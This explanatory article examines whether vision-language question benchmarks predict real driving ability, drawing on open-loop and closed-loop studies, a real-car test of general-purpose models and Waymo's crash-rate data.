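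With PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues doubled a planner's open-loop score without changing how well the simulated car drove. They applied learned corrections only to the part of each plan after the first two seconds. The open-loop test compares paths up to eight seconds ahead, but the car's controller uses only those first two seconds.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, cautions that the simulated traffic also follows IDM's rules, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. That can't explain much of IDM's lead over PDM-Open here, because when Dauner and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic instead, IDM's score fell from 77 to 76 and PDM-Open's from 54 to 50.

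Cameras matter little to planning accuracy on nuScenes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command. Its predictions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two full driving systems that use cameras. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of the data, so predicting that the car will continue as before is usually right. When Li and colleagues blanked all of VAD's camera images, VAD could no longer detect its surroundings, but its planned path hardly got worse.

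They also measured how often a predicted path hit the edge of the road, which matters for safety and which the usual measure, distance from the human's path, does not show. The small network's paths did so in 2.9% of cases and UniAD's in 1.6%, although the small network had come closer to the human's path.

### Driving in a simulator

Researchers increasingly use closed-loop simulation. Bench2Drive scores whether a system completes interactive scenarios in CARLA, and CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 uses routes of about 10 kilometres with more than 20 types of hazard, according to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that developers still often train and evaluate planners against logged human trajectories.

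*DriveHierarchy* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between answers and driving. It had 15 open VLMs answer questions from a set of 14,000 about recorded scenes, then control a simulated car in 100 scenarios. The rank correlation between overall question scores and driving, which measures how similarly the two tests order the models, was about 0.63. It was 0.66 for questions about a single moment, 0.60 for questions that combine several views, moments or objects, and 0.42 for questions about what happens next or in what order events occurred.

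None of the models drove well. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 12.6 on what appears to be a 100-point scale, and nine of the 15 scored below 1.3. The score multiplies marks for progress, safety and efficiency, so half marks on all three would give only 12.5. The correlations therefore come from comparing poor drivers with very poor ones, and they might not hold among competent systems. There were also large exceptions, such as ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, which came 12th on the questions and fourth at driving.

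Training on questions improved driving in this experiment, but it did not improve control of robot arms in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-VL-8B's driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 after training on types of question it had answered badly, none of which involved controlling a car. Training on distances and locations raised the score to 4.9, training on multiple views and relative positions to 5.2, and training on other road users' future behaviour to 4.6. Such similar gains from different material suggest a common cause. Some of the gain may have come from learning to give short, exact replies, which would also make the model's driving commands more usable. Training another copy on unrelated questions with equally short answers would test this.

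*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between answers and predicted trajectories. It tested 13 models on which parts of a scene affect the car's movement. For example, at a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing would affect the car only if they stepped into the road, while a parked car at the roadside has no effect. About five in six questions are yes/no and the rest have four options, so guessing would score 45.8% on average. The best model scored 70.6%, or 46% after adjustment for chance.

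Question accuracy and trajectory error correlated at −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but with 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderately strong link is possible. The test also used recorded trajectories, not closed-loop driving.

SimLingo, one of the 13 models, scored only 34% on the questions, and its predicted paths were off by 4.65 metres on average, a larger error than most of the other models had. Yet *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports that it achieved a leading closed-loop driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive. Parsing failures may have lowered its question score, since Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable replies as wrong. It may also perform worse on real streets than on simulated ones. Still, a developer who relied on the questions would have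 rejected one of the best-performing models in that simulator.

### General models in a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked with cones, while a person sat ready to brake. Each model received camera images and set the steering, the speed and how long to continue. The car could keep moving while the model worked out its next command. By the time GPT-6 Astra issued a command, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the model's last image was taken.

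Each model had up to three attempts. Astra reached the finish zone on its second attempt, after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, whereas a person would need well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way at best. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never passed the first corner, reaching 11% and 6%.

After each failure, the models had to explain what had gone wrong. Their explanations were largely accurate, but two models drove no better afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the colours of the cones to decide which side of the lane they marked. It identified this mistake and said it would ignore the colours, then drove straight on and failed in the same place. Grok 4.6 planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but on its next attempt the car had stopped before each new command arrived. Both models could have earned full marks on a multiple-choice test that asked what each should change.

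These results come from one conversation per model, so they don't establish a reliable ranking. The car also couldn't turn tightly, which made late corrections harder.

### Crashes per million miles

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles on public roads through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

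Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. The reduction is between 79% and 85%, allowing for chance variation in the 185 crashes but not for error in the estimate for human drivers.

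The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The city figures are uncertain because the overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes in total. Still, the differences between cities are a reason not to assume that an average will hold in a new one.

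Road data covers things that a question set leaves out. A crash rate depends on the sensors, brakes and software working together, and on how other people react to the car. It also reflects situations that no question writer anticipated, weighted by how often the cars encounter them.

Crash rates can miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had after similar incidents in May. The state said the changes made after the May incidents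 had not stopped cars from entering construction zones.

A question about whether to enter a closed construction zone would have an obvious answer, but on the road the car must also recognise the closure in time. The state's account doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars failed to detect the closure, misunderstood it or planned the wrong response.

Rare harms also take a long time to measure. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. By then, the system may have changed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Remote staff also help cars that run into problems, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software.

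The crash figures don't directly show whether question scores predict safety. Testing that would require several systems with both question scores and enough miles on comparable roads. Meanwhile, engineers could turn incidents such as the freeway closure into tests at the other levels, by asking a system about the camera images and then having it approach the same closure in a simulator. A system that recognised the closure in the images but drove into it in the simulator would need a different fix from one that never recognised it.
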